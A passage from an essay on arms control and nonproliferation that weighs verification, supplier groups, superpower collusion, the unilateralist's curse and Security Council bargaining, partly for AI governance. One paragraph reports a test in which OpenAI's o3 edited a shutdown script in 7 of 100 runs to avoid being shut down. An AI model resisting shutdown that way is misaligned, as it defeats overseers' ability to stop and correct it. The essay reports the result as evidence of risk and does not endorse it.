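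A treaty still needs better verification than export controls do. The United States can impose export controls without China's agreement, and they may slow China down even if some goods get through. A treaty that China can evade could leave the United States worse off than no treaty, because the United States would have limited itself while China carried on. Poor verification is therefore a good reason to refuse a binding cap today. It is also a reason to develop better methods and to begin with limits on things that inspectors can count. Once those methods work, verification will no longer be a reason to refuse a cap.

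### What a temporary lead is worth

McBride and Thierer warn that if the United States accepts new limits, other countries will use the time to catch up or race ahead. But American defenders of freedom of action do not generally claim that the lead will last forever. Krauthammer expected other great powers to equal the United States in "perhaps another generation or so". Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that Western control over the key inputs to AI will last five to ten years, and they think good policy could make it ten.

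A temporary lead can be a reason to negotiate early, because a country gets the best terms while others want what it has. If China favours AI arms control because it is behind, as Dodge and Hochberg believe, then Washington has leverage now that it may not have in ten years. Ikenberry's theory of strategic restraint supports this approach.

China could leave the agreement, or start cheating, as soon as it caught up. The United States would then have given up part of its lead for a promise that China kept only while the United States was strong enough not to need it. So waiting makes sense if the American lead is growing, if better verification is likely soon, or if the available deal would slow American companies more than Chinese ones. Negotiating now makes more sense if the lead is shrinking and the deal would leave behind something hard to undo, such as inspectors already working in both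 countries. Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot", but even if that is true, the size of the lead matters less to this decision than whether it is growing or shrinking.

A lead also does not protect a country from its own technology. Dodge and Hochberg cite a test in which Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, told OpenAI's model o3 to allow itself to be shut down. In 7 of 100 runs, the model edited the shutdown script to prevent this. The test was contrived, but Dodge and Hochberg take it as a sign that AI models may need to be treated as agents in their own right. They still recommend going as fast as possible. If the models are part of the danger, following this advice could make the leading country the first to be harmed.

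### Partners without a universal body

Few of these writers oppose all joint action. Krauthammer wanted a successor to COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its allies withheld technology from the Soviet bloc. McBride and Thierer call dialogue on AI safety wise and object only to binding constraints. Bolton comes closest to opposing joint action in general, but he later helped create the Proliferation Security Initiative, in which willing governments cooperate to intercept weapons shipments without a treaty or a secretariat.

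American officials make the same distinction. In 2025 they argued that the UN was the wrong place to manage AI and said they preferred to work with like-minded nations, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. The programmes Kratsios announced in New Delhi included an initiative on standards for AI agents and a new fund at the World Bank, a multilateral institution. The administration also agreed to a dialogue on AI with China in the same month that it told the Security Council it rejected global governance.

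The complaints about consensus and slow committees therefore apply mainly to bodies that are open to everyone. A few allies can agree on stricter terms, and do so faster. But even a small group limits American freedom of action. Dodge and Hochberg say the only model likely to work is "unilateral", yet they also call for coordination among allied industries and pressure on allied governments, because some of the inputs they want to withhold from China are under allied control. An ally that makes equipment China needs can refuse to go along or ask for something in return.

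## The argument for supplier groups and agreements among great powers

A few countries that control a technology can agree to stop it spreading without waiting for everyone else. Their agreement will last only if somebody bears the burden of enforcing it and the countries left out have a reason to tolerate it. Scholars give two main explanations of how the nuclear nonproliferation regime met these conditions. One is that the United States led the regime and bore the burden of enforcing it. The other is that the United States and the Soviet Union, though enemies in most other matters, colluded to keep others from getting nuclear weapons.

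### When one country leads and pays

The political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons gives the first account in *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, a book about how the regime began and how Washington persuaded most of the world to join it. A hegemon is a state much more powerful than the others. According to *Durable institution under fire?*, an article that cites Gibbons, the idea fits an older theory that a dominant power creates order by setting common rules and enforcing them. Its first supporters were thinking of free trade.

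The United States bears much of the burden of preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. It keeps troops and some nuclear weapons abroad to protect its allies, gives money and intelligence to international inspectors, and presses other governments to impose sanctions. NTI's *5 Big Things the U.S. Government Can Do* argues that it also gets a matching share of the benefits. These benefits are that crises are easier to manage and nuclear war is less likely than if more allies had nuclear weapons, according to *Preventing an Era of Nuclear Anarchy* (2025), a report by a task force of former officials and scholars convened by Harvard's Belfer Center and two other institutes.

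Allies give up the option of building nuclear weapons in return for American protection, which Washington can threaten to withdraw. In the 1970s and 1980s it told Taiwan and South Korea that they could lose civil nuclear assistance, arms sales and their whole security relationship with the United States. Both abandoned their weapons programmes. Washington never had to carry out the threats, which is partly why leading was not too great a burden. The same approach failed with Pakistan because the United States wanted to stop the weapons programme while staying on good terms with Pakistan.

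Countries outside the American alliances have weaker reasons to comply. They can get help with nuclear energy if they accept safeguards, and they risk sanctions if they cheat.

A regime that depends on one country is vulnerable if that country grows weaker or loses interest. Bell et al. (2023) argue that everything that made American nonproliferation policy effective is now in decline, so Washington will have to "pay more" for each deal. Other scholars, including John Ikenberry, doubt that international rules need a dominant power to survive. *Durable institution under fire?* replies that these scholars have not examined the nuclear regime in detail, which may be true but doesn't show that they are wrong about it.

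### When rivals collude

*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) argues that the regime needed both superpowers. In its theory, the superpowers act as a cartel that forces some countries to comply, while most other countries comply voluntarily under a "grand bargain". The cartel and the bargain depend on each other.

In an example with invented numbers, stopping one country from getting the bomb is worth 6 units to each superpower, and forcing the country to stop takes 10 units of resources. Neither superpower would do it alone, but if they split the burden equally, each contributes 5 units and comes out ahead. If each can spare only 30 units, however, together they can coerce only six countries, and more than 30 have explored nuclear weapons at some time. The superpowers therefore have enough resources for coercion only if most countries don't need to be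 coerced.

Sharing the burden was one reason for the superpowers to collude. Maddux (2017) points out in *Article Review Forum 68*, a collection of reviews by historians and political scientists, that each also wanted to avoid being exploited by the other. If Washington had restrained its allies while Moscow armed its own, the United States would have faced more nuclear-armed enemies with fewer nuclear-armed allies.

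Countries that forgo nuclear weapons get some assurance about their neighbours, in addition to the NPT's promises of peaceful nuclear technology and disarmament. Two hostile neighbours may both be better off without the bomb, yet each may build one for fear that the other will. If both expect the great powers to stop whichever one tries, neither needs to start, so coercing a few countries makes it safer for the rest to comply. The historian Hal Brands, one of the reviewers in the forum, considers this expectation of great-power enforcement crucial to the theory.

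Coe and Vaynman trace the collusion to the superpowers' early experience of proliferation, which disrupted their alliances. France and China built bombs and became much harder for their former protectors to influence. Coe and Vaynman also compiled data on how the superpowers reacted when countries failed to join or obey the nonproliferation treaty, and the data supported their predictions. They conclude that the regime has substantially reduced proliferation, which earlier studies had not found.

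Leopoldo Nuti, another reviewer in Maddux's forum, thinks Coe and Vaynman give too much weight to France and China. In his view, the superpowers cooperated because the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in nuclear strength, which left each exposed to the other's weapons, and because Moscow feared a West German bomb. If Nuti is right, China might become more cooperative as its arsenal grows, whereas if Coe and Vaynman are right, a bigger arsenal may change little until an ally of one of the great powers gets the bomb and stops deferring to its protector.

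### From the Baruch Plan to the nonproliferation treaty

The United States tried two other approaches before it turned to supplier groups and agreements among great powers. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have given an international body control over nuclear raw materials and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews studies that attribute the plan's failure to causes including growing hostility between the superpowers, fears for national sovereignty, too much secrecy and American domestic politics. One of the studies concludes that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

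The order of events gave Moscow grounds for this suspicion. The United States would have kept its bombs until the control system was working, while the Soviet Union, which had none, would have had to admit inspectors and give up its programme first. Even if Washington was sincere, the Soviet Union would have been the weaker party throughout the transition.

Congress meanwhile passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which barred the government from sharing nuclear weapons information with any other country, including Britain, whose scientists had helped build the first bombs. The American monopoly still ended in 1949, when the Soviet Union, whose spies had penetrated the wartime bomb project, tested a weapon. Britain tested one in 1952, and in 1958 Congress changed the law so that the United States and Britain could cooperate again.

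China's first nuclear test, on 16 October 1964, made it the fifth nuclear power. The world already had about 36,000 nuclear weapons, and American officials disagreed about whether to try to prevent more countries from getting them. President Lyndon Johnson asked a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defense, for advice. Among other questions, the committee considered whether some new nuclear powers might be useful, for instance as a counterweight to China and the Soviet Union.

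The Gilpatric Committee unanimously opposed any further spread of nuclear weapons. Its January 1965 report called such spread, to friends as well as enemies, a "grave threat" to American security. It recommended alliances that depended on members staying non-nuclear, more cooperation on nuclear energy, international agreements, and pressure on countries that seemed likely to build weapons. The committee also wanted the United States to set an example in its own nuclear policy. Most of this fits Gibbons's account of American leadership, but the committee considered international agreements necessary, and the most important of them needed Soviet help.

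American and Soviet diplomats went on to draft most of the NPT. The Carnegie Endowment says the two governments "co-author[ed]" the rules for nuclear technology. Smaller countries were active in the negotiations, and Mexico and Ireland were among the treaty's influential supporters. But the superpowers did much of the persuading. West Germany signed in 1969 under pressure from both, according to the Task Force on Nuclear Proliferation and U.S. National Security.

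The NPT succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed partly because it required less of the Soviet Union. The Soviets could keep their weapons, and the treaty protected them from a danger they particularly feared. One of the studies Hatz reviews argues that such a treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw an advantage in stopping further spread. Countries without nuclear weapons accepted the strictest limits.

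### Closing the gaps

In May 1974, India carried out what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. The test showed that a buyer could use civilian technology to make a bomb, and that one careless supplier could make the others' caution ineffective.

Seven countries founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group in response: the United States, the Soviet Union, Canada, West Germany, France, Japan and Britain. France did not join the NPT until 1992, so the group included an important seller that the treaty did not bind. Soviet membership is good evidence for Coe and Vaynman's argument. Moscow had signed a treaty of friendship with India only three years before the test but still helped make another such test harder.

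Members of a supplier group share the cost of restricting exports. A company that loses a sale because of the rules is less likely to lose it to a competitor in another member country. Buyers have somewhat less choice, and they comply mainly because every major seller sets similar conditions. The arrangement weakens as soon as a capable seller stays outside the group. Pakistani technology, for example, helped the nuclear programmes of Iran, Libya and North Korea.

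George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative in 2003 to intercept shipments that export controls had failed to stop. Participating governments agree to search suspicious ships in their own ports and waters, and to consider letting others board ships that fly their flag. They use their existing powers under national and international law. Each government pays for its own operations and decides case by case whether to take part, which made the initiative quick to set up but gives no assurance that anyone will act. The initiative relied heavily on American leadership. Russia joined, but China did not.

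The following year, the Security Council instead set legal duties for more than 190 governments through resolution 1540. All five permanent members were among the fifteen governments that adopted it. The resolution is probably the clearest case of great powers making a rule for everyone else, but they left most of the work and expense to national governments.

The nonproliferation regime's overall record is impressive. Only North Korea has acquired nuclear weapons in the past 25 years, and more states have abandoned weapons programmes than have nuclear weapons today. We cannot tell from these numbers how many countries would have built weapons without the regime, since most never showed much interest. It is also hard to separate the effects of leadership from those of collusion, because the regime had both during the Cold War.

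Later events give each account some support. The regime grew in the 1990s, when the Soviet Union was gone and American power was at its height. France and China joined the NPT in 1992, and in 1995 the parties made the treaty permanent. This fits Gibbons's argument, although all five recognised nuclear powers also backed the 1995 decision. Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has used its veto to block further UN sanctions on North Korea and Iran. The United States still has its own sanctions, but it cannot close the Russian border to trade. This supports Coe and Vaynman's claim that enforcement needs the other great powers.

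### The complaint that these groups are cartels

The countries left out can fairly object that the members wrote the rules to suit themselves. *Durable institution under fire?* cites a description of the result as "a managed system of deterrence" for the nuclear powers and "a managed system of abstinence" for everyone else. Many non-nuclear countries are unhappy that suppliers limit their access to nuclear energy and that the nuclear powers have made little progress towards disarmament. By 2025, 98 parties to the NPT had signed or joined a newer treaty that bans nuclear weapons altogether.

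Defenders reply that the excluded countries benefit too. A country without the bomb is usually safer if its neighbours don't have one either, and it avoids the expense of an arms race. Supporters of the newer treaty have also remained in the NPT, which suggests they care more about holding the nuclear powers to the bargain than about leaving it.

This reply is a better explanation of why countries stay than a reason for them to do more. The Task Force on Nuclear Proliferation and U.S. National Security warns that non-nuclear countries will be reluctant to strengthen inspections or export controls if the nuclear powers accept no new limits themselves. The failure of three NPT review conferences in a row, most recently in 2026, is consistent with that warning. The cartel can probably maintain the old rules without satisfying the countries it excludes, but it needs their consent to improve those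 rules.

Hatz describes a proposal called "Chips for Peace", whose members would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits widely and withhold essential inputs from countries that stayed out. Critics of such clubs fear that they would deepen the divide between countries with advanced technology and countries without it. This objection may be harder to answer for AI than for nuclear weapons. A country can give up nuclear weapons and still run nuclear power stations, but one that cannot buy advanced chips, which Washington and some partners already restrict, loses many civilian uses of AI along with the dangerous ones. The club would have to offer outsiders a great deal of access in return, which would conflict with its purpose of limiting access.

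### Exceptions for friends

A leader that enforces the rules can also exempt its friends from them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed in response to India's first nuclear test, requires a non-nuclear-weapon state to place all its nuclear facilities under safeguards before members will sell it reactors and fuel. In September 2008, under strong American pressure, the group exempted India from this rule, although India had nuclear weapons and was still outside the NPT. The exemption gave India much of what the treaty promises only to countries that renounce nuclear weapons.

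The waiver for India made the rules look negotiable, though its supporters had some good arguments. India had never joined the NPT, so it had broken no promise under it, and it agreed to put more of its civilian reactors under safeguards. No new nuclear power has appeared since, so the exception did not set off the rush that some critics feared. The Task Force on Nuclear Proliferation and U.S. National Security lists the American nuclear agreement with India among the great-power decisions that have weakened the regime, along with China's nuclear cooperation with Pakistan and Russia's arms purchases from North Korea, though it does not treat them as equally serious. China was helping Pakistan long before the 2008 waiver, but the waiver made American objections to that help less convincing.

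The United States had made exceptions before India. It tried to keep Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from getting nuclear weapons, and when it failed, it urged them to keep the weapons hidden and untested. Two scholars whose work Maddux's forum discusses see this as a sign of how seriously Washington took proliferation. The reviewers are less sure. Brands quotes Harold Brown, President Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, as saying of Pakistan's programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being". Nuti thinks the superpowers generally put their rivalry ahead of nonproliferation when the two conflicted.

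A different objection is that Washington made too few exceptions. American Affairs argues that applying a single nonproliferation policy to every country after the Cold War was a serious error, and that the United States was wrong to prevent Ukraine from obtaining working nuclear weapons. Russia's invasion strengthens this argument, since Ukraine had sent the Soviet weapons on its territory to Russia in return for security assurances.

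The task force rejected the idea that the United States would benefit if more of its allies had nuclear weapons. Its main reasons are that an ally's government may change, that each exception makes the next country harder to refuse, and that an enemy may attack before the new weapons are ready. South Korea, for instance, would be vulnerable to North Korean or Chinese strikes while it was building a bomb. These are strong reasons for Washington to oppose such programmes, but they are less convincing to a country that doubts Washington would defend it.

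### Whether the great powers can still agree

An agreement now has to satisfy three leading nuclear powers instead of two. China stayed outside the main nonproliferation bodies until the 1980s and 1990s, and has never been used to cooperating with Washington as Moscow once was. It chaired talks on North Korea's nuclear programme in 2003 but now ignores UN sanctions against the country. Russia needs North Korean and Iranian arms for its war in Ukraine. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, judged the near-term prospects for American cooperation with either power on nuclear risks "very dim", but saw no reason to assume they would stay that way.

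Ariel Petrovics is more hopeful in *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, a January 2026 Quincy Institute brief. She argues that cooperation serves American, Russian and Chinese interests and has often begun when relations were bad. If Russia and China keep expanding their arsenals and protecting North Korea and Iran, they may find more American weapons near their borders, or independent arsenals in Poland, Germany, Japan or South Korea. Moscow's similar fear of a West German bomb helped produce the NPT.

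A shared interest may still not be enough. Russia needs North Korean shells now, while a Polish or German bomb is a distant possibility that Russian leaders may not take seriously. Each power might also hope that the others will do the unpleasant work of restraining their partners. If Washington tries to make the danger more vivid by hinting that its allies might build nuclear weapons, it could encourage them to do so, which is why the task force warns against using allied proliferation as a threat.

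### What the Belfer task force and the Quincy Institute recommend

The task force met from October 2024 to July 2025 and modelled its work on the Gilpatric Committee's. Its members had served presidents of both parties. Like the committee, they agreed unanimously that the United States should oppose the spread of nuclear weapons to any country, friendly or hostile. Many of them had helped to run this policy, which may help explain why they wanted to keep it. But they expect it to become harder to carry out, and think that three to five more states could plausibly seek nuclear weapons in the next decade.

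Allies come first among their recommendations. They want the United States to renew its promises of protection, get allies to build stronger conventional forces, and tell them privately what consequences they would face for pursuing a nuclear programme. They also want it to seek a joint pledge against proliferation from the five recognised nuclear powers, keep its moratorium on nuclear tests, and lead a coalition to raise the IAEA's regular budget, which has been frozen for more than a decade and has lost value to inflation.

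The task force also wants the United States to sell more reactors, because a supplier can attach conditions to what it sells. China and Russia led about 84% of the world's new reactor projects in early 2025. The task force wants Congress to update American sanctions laws as well. Those laws reserve their harshest economic penalties for a country that explodes a nuclear device, so the penalties might not apply to one that builds a weapon without testing it. The task force would keep military force as a last resort.

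Petrovics gives priority to cooperation among the great powers. She recommended that the United States accept a Russian offer to extend New START for a year, but the treaty expired soon after her brief appeared. Her other main proposals are better hotlines with Russia and China and three-way talks on equal limits for particular warheads or delivery systems. She also suggests using the Proliferation Security Initiative to keep nuclear materials from smugglers, but China does not take part, which limits how much the initiative can help the three countries cooperate.

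Equal limits would be hard to negotiate. China may have more than 1,000 operational warheads by 2030, according to the task force, but that would still be well below the American and Russian totals. A limit near American levels would leave China free to keep building, and one near Chinese levels would require cuts that the United States and Russia have shown no sign of accepting. Starting with a single type of weapon, as Petrovics proposes, may narrow the gap, but China has so far refused to discuss limits at all.

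The task force and Petrovics differ mostly on what the United States should do if the other great powers refuse to cooperate. The task force says American strategy "cannot hinge on partnership with Russia or China", and most of its programme could go ahead with allies alone. Petrovics thinks that such efforts cost more and achieve less without Russian and Chinese support, especially against countries like North Korea that hardly trade with the United States. It probably makes sense to begin with the measures that need only allies, since they don't rule out a later agreement with Russia or China. One exception is stationing American nuclear weapons in more allied countries, which the task force advises against for now, partly because rival powers might respond by withholding cooperation.

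## When one state's action is enough

How many countries must cooperate depends partly on the problem. One country can discover a vaccine that protects everybody, but eradicating a disease requires action by every country where it circulates. The economist Scott Barrett built a theory on this difference in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). The book is about global public goods, which benefit every country whether or not it helped pay for them and do not run out as more countries benefit. Protection from a pandemic nearly fits this definition.

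Every government is tempted to let others pay for such things. A state can tax its own people if they would rather not contribute, but no world government can tax states. Agreements among states must therefore be self-enforcing, as Barrett put it in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), meaning that each member must find it worthwhile to comply without being compelled.

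### Best efforts, combined efforts and weakest links

Barrett sorts these problems by whose contribution decides the result. In a single best effort, only the most successful contributor matters. Jonathan Anomaly's review of the book, also titled *Why Cooperate?* (2009), gives the example of a missile system that could divert an asteroid. Developing a vaccine is similar. Suppose it costs 5 units and is worth 8 to the United States. Washington would pay for it even if nobody else contributed. But if the disease rarely reaches rich countries, the vaccine might be worth 20 to the world and only 1 to the United States. Washington could still develop it alone but would have little reason to. In practice, Barrett reports, effective vaccines exist for diseases that threaten everyone, but not for those that threaten only the poorest countries.

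Reducing stockpiles is an aggregate effort, meaning that each state's contribution adds to the total. If the United States dismantled 1,000 nuclear warheads, the world total would fall by about 8% from its January 2025 level. A country with 100 warheads would reduce it by less than 1% even if it gave up all of them. A state with a large stockpile can therefore achieve something by cutting its own arsenal, though others can cancel the reduction by building more. The danger also falls more slowly than the number of warheads, because a war fought with the remaining 11,000 would be almost as terrible.

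Barrett's examples of aggregate efforts are protecting the ozone layer and slowing climate change. The Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that destroy ozone, imposed trade sanctions on countries outside it once enough others had signed, so staying out became expensive. The Kyoto Protocol limited the greenhouse gas emissions of only 38 wealthy countries and left more than 150 others free to benefit without contributing. Barrett attributes much of the difference in the treaties' results to their design. Anomaly thinks this explanation is incomplete because ozone-destroying chemicals had cheap substitutes and fossil fuels did not. His point about substitutes may also apply to weapons, since Trager thinks some powerful states gave up biological weapons because they believed they already had better ones.

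In a weakest-link problem, the worst performer decides the result. *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* cites a classic 1983 example of an island surrounded by dykes, where the lowest dyke determines how well everyone is protected. Polio eradication is also a weakest-link problem, because one country that fails to eliminate the disease can leave the rest exposed to it.

The remedy depends on why a country fails to act. *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?* describes one situation in which countries will eliminate a disease only if they are convinced that all the others will too, so they need reassurance. In another, the last country has no reason to eliminate the disease even after everyone else has, so the others must reward or penalise it. Some countries are unable to act. According to the task force's preface, smallpox eradication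 may have been possible only because of a break in Sudan's civil war, which the World Health Organization had no power to stop.

Laboratory containment is closest to the weakest-link type. A pathogen that escapes from one careless laboratory can infect people in countries with excellent laboratories. *The Corona-Pandemic* similarly argues that a COVID-19 outbreak anywhere puts all other countries at risk.

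### What one country can change

Suppose ten states each have a 1% chance per year of a catastrophic release, and a release in one does not affect the chance of a release in another. The chance that none has a release in a given year is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90.4%, so the joint risk of at least one release is about 9.6%. If one state cuts its own risk to zero, the other nine still have a 1% risk each, and the joint risk is about 8.6%. That state bears the full burden of its improvement but still faces about nine-tenths of the original risk. A programme that halved the risk in all ten states would reduce the joint risk much further, to about 4.9%.

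When the states' risks are equal, the problem behaves almost like a sum, because each state accounts for about a tenth of the danger. It becomes a weakest-link problem when one state is much more careless than the others. If that state has a 10% risk and the other nine have 1% each, the joint risk is 17.8%. A careful state that makes its laboratories perfectly safe lowers this only to 17.0%, while the careless state could lower it to 8.6% by doing the same. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) calls such intermediate cases "weaker-link". American restraint alone would reduce the joint risk a lot if American laboratories were the main source of it, but very little if the main source were elsewhere.

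Export bans that need several suppliers have a similar weakness. If three countries can each supply a technology, and each keeps to a ban with probability 0.9, the chance that all three do is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. If the United States made its own compliance certain, the chance would rise only to 0.81. With a single supplier, it would already be 0.9. A ban's reliability therefore depends heavily on how many countries can actually make the product, such as an advanced chip.

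These calculations assume that states do not react to one another, but much of the dispute over American unilateralism is about whether they do. Suppose Washington makes its own part of the three-country ban certain, but in a way that offends its partners, so that each now complies with probability 0.8. The probability that the ban holds then falls from 0.73 to 0.64. If American pressure instead raises each partner's probability of compliance to 0.95, the ban holds with probability 0.90. Washington's action makes the ban more likely to hold as long as neither partner's probability falls below about 0.85. Restraint in laboratories can also spread. If one state cut its risk to zero and its example persuaded three others to do the same, the joint risk would fall from 9.6% to about 5.9%.

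### The unilateralist's curse

Sometimes one state's action is enough to put every country at risk. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine twenty countries that can each cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide that the risks are too great. The twentieth disagrees and goes ahead, so the others are subject to a policy they rejected.

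Suppose five well-meaning, careful actors are considering a harmful act, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it to be good. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one acts is about 41%. In general, if each of N actors has a probability p of making the mistake, the chance that someone acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which approaches certainty as N grows.

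This happens because the most optimistic actor decides for everyone. Auctions have the same problem. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner may have paid too much, since every other bidder thought the item was worth less, so a sensible bidder offers less than her own estimate. Similarly, a state that finds itself alone in wanting to act should consider whether the others' reluctance is a sign that its own judgement is wrong, and should require a larger expected benefit before going ahead. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much larger in one version of the model. If each actor's estimate is typically off by 1 unit, two actors should each act only if they estimate a benefit of at least 0.54, and four actors only if they estimate at least 1.

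Other suggested remedies are for actors to share their evidence, take a vote, or leave the decision to an existing institution. National law may not be enough, because the country most in favour of an act is also the most likely to permit it. A fair vote is also hard to organise. If only those capable of the act can vote, the electorate leaves out anyone who gave up the capability because they thought it was a bad idea. A vote on nuclear policy among the nine nuclear-armed states, for example, would exclude South Africa, which dismantled its bombs.

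The curse applies to states when any one of several can act alone, everyone bears the effects, and they disagree because of honest, independent errors. Publishing instructions for making a dangerous pathogen fits these conditions well. A preventive strike fits less well, since few states can carry one out and a government may order it for its own benefit, knowing that others will suffer. Better evidence about the common good would not change that government's decision. Allies that share intelligence may not make independent errors either. If all five actors rely on the same report and reach the same conclusion, the chance that at least one acts wrongly is 10% instead of 41%. But their agreement is then no stronger evidence than a single opinion, and a vote among them would not correct the mistake.

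Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly support their advice. Much of what people now regard as progress began with dissidents whom most of their contemporaries opposed. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked documents about the Vietnam War that his colleagues presumably thought should stay secret. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum reply, emphasizes this admission. But successes may be easier to remember than failures, as Bostrom and colleagues suggest. The record of past dissidents is also a poor guide to extreme-risk technologies, because a hundred useful acts of defiance might not make up for one engineered pandemic.

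### When a veto is worse

Requiring everyone to agree creates the opposite risk. Suppose an act is useful, but each of the five permanent members of the Security Council has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it harmful. If each vetoes what it judges harmful, the chance that at least one blocks the act is again 41%. A group that requires unanimity to prevent rash action will therefore often fail to act when it should. The table shows how often five actors, each wrong 10% of the time, would take a harmful action or block a useful one under different rules.

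| Who must agree | Chance that a harmful act goes ahead | Chance that a useful act fails |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 41% | 0.001% |
| At least three of the five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

Majority voting does best when acting wrongly and waiting wrongly are about equally serious. A veto does more harm than good when waiting is dangerous and a mistaken action is easy to undo. For example, the owner of a suspicious ship loses a day if officials search it and find nothing, but a weapon may reach its buyer if they wait for unanimous permission. Releasing an altered organism into the wild is different, because a government that waits can still release it next year but cannot call it back once it is released.

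In practice, states often use vetoes to serve their own interests rather than through honest error. The Soviet Union vetoed new members of the United Nations, the United States has vetoed resolutions to protect Israel, and Russia and China have blocked resolutions on Syria. Governments usually say such votes serve the common good, and some may believe it. In 2011, for instance, Washington said that a resolution condemning Israeli settlements would hinder peace talks. But if a permanent member is protecting a partner, the chance that it will block a useful resolution against that partner may be close to 100%, and sharing more evidence won't change its vote.

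### Bargaining when one side can act alone

A state that can act without a resolution can go ahead even if another state vetoes the resolution, and this gives it leverage over the others. Suppose two parties can gain 10 units in total from an agreement. Without one, the stronger party can get 6 by acting alone and the weaker can get 1, which are called their outside options. Agreement creates 3 units more than the two could get separately, and if they split those evenly, the stronger party ends up with 7.5 and the weaker with 2.5. If both had outside options of 1, there would be 8 units to split and each would end up with 5, so the stronger party gains 2.5 units from its better outside option even though it doesn't use it.

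This way of dividing the gain may exaggerate the advantage. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) called a similar method naive. In their analysis, an outside option affects the deal only if the party would really leave to take it. Starting from an even split of 5 each, a party with an option of 6 would leave, so the other must offer it 6 and keep 4. A party with an option of 4 would not leave, because it already gets 5, so it gains nothing by threatening to. Under the first method, that party would get 6.5 if the other's option were 1. Their experiment supported their prediction over the conventional one. If bargaining between states works the same way, Washington gains little by threatening to act alone unless acting alone would be better for it than the deal on offer.

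The political scientist Erik Voeten (2001), in *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action*, applied this kind of reasoning to the United States after the Cold War. In his model, a superpower that can act outside the UN Security Council, alone or with an ally, can win agreements that other members would otherwise veto. They accept because they prefer a resolution they helped write to American action they cannot influence. The superpower usually settles for less than it wanted. The model challenges critics of American unilateralism because it implies that the ability to act alone can produce more multilateral action.

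Good Authority's *All this has happened before … and it will happen again* (2013) describes the change Voeten was trying to explain. From 1945 to 1989, the Council approved 15 peacekeeping operations and passed 22 resolutions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which can authorise force. From 1990 to 1998, it approved 31 operations and passed 145 such resolutions. While the Soviet Union existed, American intervention without the Council's approval might have led to a dangerous confrontation. Afterwards, the American threat to act without approval became more believable, and Russia had more reason to bargain. But better relations with Moscow could have produced much of the increase, so the numbers alone do not confirm Voeten's model.

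The bargaining can also fail if Russia doubts that the United States will act. Russia may then hold out for better terms until Washington goes ahead alone, which both would have preferred to avoid. Voeten suggests that his model helps explain the failure to agree on Kosovo, over which NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 without the Council's authorisation. Uncertainty can also lead the other members to approve an intervention because they fear that Washington will act anyway, even though it would not have acted without their approval.

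The United States and Russia bargained again over Syria's chemical weapons. In September 2013, with the United States threatening to attack, they agreed on an initial plan for disarming the Syrian government to put to the Security Council. Good Authority likened this to Bosnia and Haiti, where bargaining ended in authorised action, whereas bargaining over Kosovo and Iraq failed. Russia had a further reason to reach a deal, because each intervention without a resolution makes its veto look less important.

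### Fear and domestic politics

The value of a government's outside option depends on how much that government thinks removing the danger is worth. Suppose that acting alone against a weapons programme would bring losses of 4 units. A government that values removing the danger at 10 has an outside option of 6, while one that values it at 5 has an outside option of 1, even if both have the same aircraft and the same target. American military power changed little between 2000 and 2002, but the attacks of 11 September 2001 changed how much harm officials thought inaction might bring.

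Governments that do not fear a technology have less reason to bargain over it. If one side doubts the danger, it might put the total gain from an agreement at 6 units instead of 10, less than the 7 the two sides could get separately in the earlier example. Kratsios, who thinks people fear AI too much, presumably sees an AI treaty this way.

American voters often dislike foreign interventions, and Security Council approval can make them more willing to support one. It also makes it easier for other countries to help, which reduces the burden of intervening. A superpower therefore has good reasons to seek approval even when it could act without it. *Coercion Through IOs* notes that turning to an international institution complicates policy and takes away some of a state's autonomy, yet superpowers sometimes do it even when they want to use force. According to Voeten (2005), in *The Political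 Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize the Use of Force*, governments have behaved since at least the 1991 Gulf War as if failing to get the Council's approval would hurt them.

The Senate can strengthen a president's bargaining position. If the partner believes senators will reject any treaty worth less than 8 to the United States, an American negotiator can ask for 8 instead of 7.5, and the partner will still do better with 2 than with its outside option of 1. But if senators insist on 9.5, no deal is possible. The need for 67 votes may also lead a president to act alone, even when a treaty would reduce the danger more.

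### What the models leave out

In these models the weaker party accepts 2.5 units because its only alternative is worth 1. If governments care about dignity as much as Prestowitz thinks, some would refuse such an unequal offer. A better alternative for Washington could then make agreement less likely by tempting it to offer less.

Outside options also change over time, for instance when a country starts making a technology it used to buy. If the weaker party's option rose from 1 to 4 while the stronger party's stayed at 6, the two could get 10 units separately, so an agreement worth 10 would gain them nothing. A model of a single bargain also cannot show how a broken promise affects the next bargain.

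Treating each country as one actor overlooks other difficulties. A government may sincerely support an export ban that its companies evade, and the people deciding whether to publish a pathogen's genome or release an AI model may not work for any government. If five countries each have four laboratories able to make the same discovery, the unilateralist's curse applies to twenty decision-makers rather than five. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does so rises from 41% to 88%.

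## Whether military force stops a nuclear programme

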